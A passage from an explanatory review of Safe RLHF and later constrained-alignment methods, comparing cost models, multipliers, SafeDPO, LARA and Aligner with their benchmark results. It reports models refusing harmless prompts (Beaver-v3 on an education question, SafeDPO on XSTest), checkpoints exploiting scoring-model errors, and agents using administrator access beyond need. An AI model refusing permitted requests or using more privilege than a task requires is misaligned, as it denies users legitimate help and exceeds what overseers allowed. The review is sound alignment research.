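Another comparison replaced the moving multiplier with reward shaping, testing fixed cost weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights made models more helpful at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but Safe RLHF did better.

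This is good evidence that an adaptive weight can beat a coarse search, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that does as well. Once λ settles, it is a fixed weight, so in theory a well-chosen constant should lead to much the same model. The best value may have fallen between two of those tested. The reward-shaping formula also doesn't divide by 1 + λ, so a weight of 100 may have overwhelmed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Safe RLHF still spares researchers the search for a good fixed weight.

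The researchers also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and harmlessness improved much less. A likely reason is that safety labels only sort answers into two groups, whereas rankings also show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so the model can be rewarded for making an unsafe answer less harmful.

Ji and colleagues ran similar tests for the BeaverTails paper, using the smaller release of its dataset. The table gives each model's win rate against Alpaca-7B, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

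| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Classifiers as cost, highest of 14 probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Classifiers as cost, average of 14 probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| RLHF on mixed preferences | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| RLHF on Anthropic's preference data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The two classifier versions used one classifier for each of the 14 harm categories. Averaging their outputs worked worst on harmlessness, probably because it gives a low score to an answer that is harmful in only one category. An answer scored 1 for promoting terrorism and 0 in every other category averages only 1/14, or about 0.07. Ji and colleagues make the related point that an answer in several categories is not necessarily worse than an answer in one.

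Safe RLHF leads training on mixed preferences by about 20 points for helpfulness and 14 for harmlessness. But, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF tests, both the data and the algorithm differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The BeaverTails results also aren't an independent replication. BeaverTails and Safe RLHF report identical figures for the reward model's accuracy (78.13%) and the cost model's agreement with safety labels (95.62%), which suggests that both papers describe the same first-round scoring models.

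### How far the results reach

The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% is too large to be measurement noise, but it applies to one 7-billion-parameter model on the project's own test. The researchers tried no other starting model, and they acknowledged that LLaMA and Alpaca were older than Llama 2. They also trained only on single questions and answers, so the results do not show how a Beaver model behaves when a user keeps pressing it over a long conversation.

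Dai and colleagues built the evaluation set themselves because they found no existing one that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. It combines prompts written for the 14 harm categories, held-out prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The last group favours the later models because it consists of prompts that an earlier Beaver model had failed on, and the later models were trained on the other nine tenths. The project's own annotators also judged the answers, so the 2.45% rate of harm is based on the same standards that the model was trained to meet.

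The way Dai and colleagues chose checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) is another reason for caution. They wanted versions that had learned enough but had not begun to exploit errors in the scoring models, so they combined human judgments on a small test set with scores from "unified" reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. Only versions that did well went on to the full evaluation. The researchers used the same procedure for every method, which makes the comparisons fairer. But it still favours versions that suit their own scoring models, and the unified cost model ranked only 70.44% of test pairs correctly. They also give no error ranges for the comparisons, so small differences between methods mean little.

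The largest gap is that the paper gives no refusal rate on harmless prompts, even though its stated aim was a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". Because the evaluation focused on safety, the helpfulness ratings mostly show how well a model handles risky questions. Each round included prompts unrelated to safety, and the annotation rules ranked flat refusals below useful guidance. This gave the training some protection against excessive caution, but it is unknown whether it was enough.

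In one of the paper's examples, a red-teamer asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 listed some, which the researchers counted as a successful attack, while Beaver-v3 declined. But a history teacher or a student preparing for a debate could ask the same question for good reasons, and Beaver-v3 would be less useful to them. Ji and colleagues noticed that models trained on Anthropic's data often avoided answering, but they did not report how often this happened with those models or with models trained using Safe RLHF.

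### Open code and models

The group released enough material for others to check much of this work. The safe-rlhf code covers the whole process, from initial instruction training through the reward and cost models to final reinforcement learning. It also includes ordinary RLHF and reward shaping, so other researchers can rerun the comparisons. The paper's supplementary files contain the preference data from all three rounds, the evaluation prompts, and the data behind the Elo ratings and other comparisons. The code has about 1,600 stars on PKU-Alignment's GitHub page.

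The group has also published the weights of all three Beaver models on Hugging Face, including *beaver-7b-v2.0* and *beaver-7b-v3.0*, along with reward and cost models. One of these is the unified cost model, *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, so others can score answers with the same kind of model that helped select the checkpoints. The Beaver licence forbids commercial use.

Beaver-v1 soon became a baseline for newer methods. *Safe RLHF* uses two scoring models and a reinforcement learning stage. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a simpler method, which trains directly on the labelled answers, first for one goal and then for the other. Most versions of this method earned higher Elo ratings than Beaver-v1 after training on the same data, though one did much worse. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later extended Safe RLHF to models that also take images.

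## What are the method's weaknesses, and how have Dai's group and others responded?

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers, which means a large number of safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones. If 90 out of 100 answers cost −2 each and the other 10 cost +10 each, the average is −0.8. This meets the limit when the safety margin d is 0, although a tenth of the answers are unsafe. The margin of 3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds would rule out this case, but not one in which the 90 safe answers cost −5 each, because the average is then −3.5. Other researchers have also criticised the way training adjusts λ and the expense of training several models to improve one.

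### Stricter limits on cost

The average cost measured in training is only an estimate from a sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, proposed a method called HC-RLHF that allows for errors in this estimate. The user chooses a failure probability δ, say 10%. The method should then return a model whose true average cost is over the limit at most 10% of the time. It has three steps:

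1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model much as in Safe RLHF, but apply the limit to the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the costs vary.
3. Have the trained model answer the test prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

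The upper bound is the average of the test costs plus t · s/√m, where m is the number of test answers, s is their standard deviation and t comes from a standard statistical table. For δ = 10%, t is about 1.3. In the example above, s is about 3.6, so with 20 test answers in the same proportions the bound is about +0.3 and the model fails a limit of zero, while with 100 it is about −0.3 and the model passes. The extra answers remove most of the uncertainty about the average, but a tenth of the answers are still unsafe.

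HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the average cost, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden harm. Its second step helps somewhat, because a model with a few very high-cost answers has a large standard deviation and needs a lower average to compensate.

HC-RLHF can return an unsafe model only if the upper bound is within the limit while the true average is above it, and a valid 90% bound falls below the true average at most 10% of the time. The proof assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and that the cost model's scores are correct. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used to give a score of zero a fixed meaning, so passing the test is weak evidence that people would judge the answers safe.

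In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. A separate experiment tested both methods once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, −9 and −12. Both met the usual limit of zero. GPT-4 also compared the harmlessness of their answers to 100 prompts, preferring HC-RLHF in 46 cases and Safe RLHF in 29, with 25 ties.

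*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RAD that deals with the harmful answers more directly. RAD sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the starting model's answers, then compares them rank by rank, so the worst 5% of one are compared with the worst 5% of the other. Ideally, the new model would do at least as well at every rank, but the constraint only requires the improvements to add up to a set amount, ignoring any ranks where the new model is worse. If every rank counts equally, big improvements in ordinary answers can satisfy the constraint even if the worst answers get worse, so RAD lets the user give the worst answers more weight.

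The tail-weighted version of RAD, which put weight only on the worst answers, gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The equally weighted version did so 92% of the time. The same cost model used in training judged these answers, and the tail-weighted version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the tail-weighted version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and called the rest ties. Results varied by several points between training runs, so this advantage may be due to chance.

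### An unstable multiplier

Dai's work on APPO had already described how λ lags behind the cost. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) made a similar criticism of constrained RLHF for language models, saying that it takes a lot of computation and is "often unstable".

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method maximises

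E[R] − λ · max{0, E[C] − b},

where b is the cost limit and λ never changes. If λ is 20 and the average cost is 0.1 above the limit, the penalty is 2. If the average is below the limit, there is no penalty and training can concentrate on helpfulness. This differs from reward shaping, which keeps subtracting cost even when a model is already safe. It also removes the lag, since the full penalty applies as soon as the average crosses the limit.

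Pandit and colleagues proved that a large enough λ keeps the violation as small as desired. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the average cost at the best solution from exceeding the limit by more than 0.1. But training may not find that solution, and the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment instead of calculating the value the theorem requires. They also acknowledge that their limit applies to the average cost, so "certifiable" in the method's name does not apply to individual answers.

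They also replaced the cost model, arguing that rankings can distort it. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons push some costs up, and this effect can outweigh that of the labels. Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They instead trained a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier on 2,500 labelled examples.

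The original cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe. The new classifier rated 786 as safe, and people agreed on 714 of them. These results are hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% agreement with human labels that Dai and colleagues reported. The new test prompts may have been very different from the original training data, or the two teams may have used the scores differently.

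In 1,172 human comparisons with Safe RLHF, the new method won 54% on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. The abstract gives about 60% for both. The cost model and the penalty changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the fixed penalty's effect. The new method's win rate for harmlessness against the older stepwise method was only 51% to 52%.

### What the convergence proof assumes

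Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, kept the moving multiplier but dropped reinforcement learning. They built on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained model satisfies

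r(answer) = β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a constant for each prompt,

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the trained and starting models, and β is the strength of the penalty. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a reward. DPO adjusts them until the preferred answer in each pair has the higher implied reward.

Du and colleagues first train one model with DPO on helpfulness pairs. They then train a second on harmlessness pairs, using the first to supply the helpfulness rewards, and update λ after each round. They proved that both the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink as the number of rounds and the amount of data grow. The proof has several assumptions:

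- Some model has an average cost strictly below the limit (one that refuses every harmful request might do), and the researchers know roughly how large λ may need to be.
- Human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true rewards and costs are bounded.
- The preference data cover the relevant prompts and answers well. A second version of the algorithm collects new data to avoid this assumption.
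- After each round, people label new answers as safe or unsafe, with many labels per answer.
- The model can set the probability of every possible answer separately, as if it were filling in a huge table.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because a neural network can't change one answer's probability without affecting others. Du and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The guarantee also applies only to a model drawn at random from all the rounds, so λ and the cost could still swing between rounds.

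The experiments also differed from the proof in other ways. Most versions used a fixed λ between 1 and 4. An adaptive version started from the model trained with λ = 2 and updated λ using PKU-Alignment's unified cost model instead of new human labels. The proof therefore doesn't establish that λ would settle in Du and colleagues' training or in Safe RLHF.

### Cheaper ways to train or choose answers

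During reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF has to keep the language model, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and the cost model in memory, along with networks that predict future scores. SafeDPO, first released in 2025, needs only the language model and a frozen copy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from a dataset of helpfulness rankings and safety labels and change the pairs as follows:

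- If the more helpful answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them so that the safe answer wins.
- If both answers are unsafe, discard the pair.

They then train with DPO. In the earlier example about stealing from a shop, the theft plan was the most helpful answer, but after the swap a refusal would be preferred to it. An optional margin increases the gap between safe and unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged, while *BSO* (2026) describes it as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the original objective.

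SafeDPO aims for a model that never gives an unsafe answer, a stricter goal that Dai and colleagues had set aside as impractical. At the theoretical optimum, unsafe answers have zero probability. A real model trained on about 27,000 examples will not reach this optimum, and what counts as unsafe still depends on the labels. SafeDPO also discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, losing information about which is worse. That information seemed to help in Safe RLHF.

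Kim and colleagues trained their own Safe RLHF model for comparison. Five people judged answers to 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. In a second test, GPT-5.1 judged answers to XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Model | Safe, human judges | Helpful, human judges | XSTest: safe answers to unsafe prompts | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
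|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.0% | 86.8% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

The human judges found almost no difference between the two methods, so SafeDPO achieved much the same result with far simpler training. On XSTest, SafeDPO was safer but refused about four times as many harmless prompts. Safe RLHF's 3.2% refusal rate on harmless prompts partly fills a gap in the original paper, which reported no such rate. It suggests that Safe RLHF does not make a model refuse everything that sounds dangerous, although Kim and colleagues tested their own version rather than a Beaver model.

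Another way to reduce training is to leave the language model unchanged and choose among its answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call their version LARA in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. In its simplest form, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and LARA picks the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, while another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. LARA picks the first if λ = 0. If λ = 0.6, the value the researchers found for Llama-3.2-3B, the scores are 2.6 and 3.6, so LARA picks the second, safer answer.

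LARA finds λ once, on a small set of prompts. A higher λ never raises the expected cost, so a simple search can find the value at which the cost just meets the limit. LARA doesn't repeatedly adjust λ as the language model changes, so λ doesn't lag behind the model. But the limit still applies to the average cost, and the right λ may change if users ask different kinds of questions.

SafeDPO trains the language model once, after which generating a reply takes no more computation than usual. LARA skips that training but still needs a reward model and a cost model, and it must generate and score several answers for every reply. If all of those answers are harmful, LARA has no safe one to choose. In the Llama tests, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and roughly as harmless, according to the Beaver scoring models. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods,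 according to both the Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini.

### The Beaver models as judges

Many of these comparisons use PKU-Alignment's reward and cost models as judges, and Kim and colleagues showed how misleading that can be. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 10, the first-round Beaver reward model scored their Safe RLHF model at 10 and SafeDPO at 1.3. The large lead disappeared when they used the unified Beaver models or GPT-based judges. Safe RLHF's high scores came partly from having been trained to score well on nearly the same models as the first-round scorers.

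Du and colleagues used the same first-round scorers. Their method scored lower than Beaver-v3 on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scorers' bias towards Beaver models may partly explain the lower score. The unified models, used to evaluate SafeDPO and LARA, are a better choice but not fully independent, because they were trained on the same project's annotations. A method trained on PKU-Alignment data has an advantage when the scoring model uses the definition of harm behind that data.

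GPT judges have a different weakness. In the LARA experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. GPT-4o-mini seemed to form one overall impression of each answer, which makes it a poor judge of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. The human ratings in the SafeDPO paper are more convincing, though they cover only 100 questions.

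### Later work by Dai's group

Dai's group also looked for methods that need fewer resources. In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues, including Dai, trained a small model to correct another model's answers. Each training example has a question, an original answer and an improved answer, and the model learns to rewrite the original or leave it alone if it is already good. Since it needs only the text of the answer, it can be attached to a commercial model whose weights are secret. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter version with 11 language models and reported average improvements of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness. Like LARA, Aligner adds computation to every reply. Unlike LARA, it can write a better answer when all the original model's attempts are bad.

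*Safe RLHF-V*, which applies the cost constraint to images and text, introduced the dataset BeaverTails-V. The dataset has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, three levels of harm and 20 harm categories. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses BeaverTails-V, reports that it has about 30,000 training examples and 590 test examples.

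The team wanted prompts in which the image contributes to the danger. The model Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the BeaverTails-V prompts when given only the text, and to 27.6% when given the images too. In an earlier dataset, SPA-VL, adding the images raised the rate only from 4.0% to 10.8%.

The paper reports that training with the constraint improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. But the team found training "highly unstable", and when a model stopped improving, they often couldn't tell whether the data, the settings or the constrained method was at fault. Dai had studied this problem before in an easier setting, simulated robots. The team added a "budget bound" to make training more stable.

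Training a separate filter on the severity labels, rather than only on whether examples were safe or unsafe, reduced the share of safe examples it wrongly flagged from 47% to 20%. Checking answers with the filter and regenerating the bad ones, for up to five rounds, improved safety by an average of 40.9% without retraining the model.

None of these methods ensures that a model stays safe if someone trains it further. Ji, Dai and colleagues found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) that further fine-tuning can undo alignment and that models tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in their original training. A model that meets the cost limit at the end of Safe RLHF may therefore no longer meet it after more training. This matters most for open models, including the Beaver models, because anyone with the weights can continue training them.

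Dai's 2026 work includes other cases in which alignment may not last or carry over. VISA deals with unintended shifts in a model's values as it learns new knowledge. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduced a test called ToolPrivBench and found that safety training does not reliably carry over to an agent's choice of tools. For example, an agent might use an administrator account to read a file that an ordinary account could open. A cost model that scores only the text would miss this problem if the agent's final answer were harmless.

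A narrow range of annotators labeled BeaverTails, so a cost model trained on their labels may set the wrong limit for people who judge harm differently. Dai has also worked on finding consensus across cultures, which is relevant to this problem.
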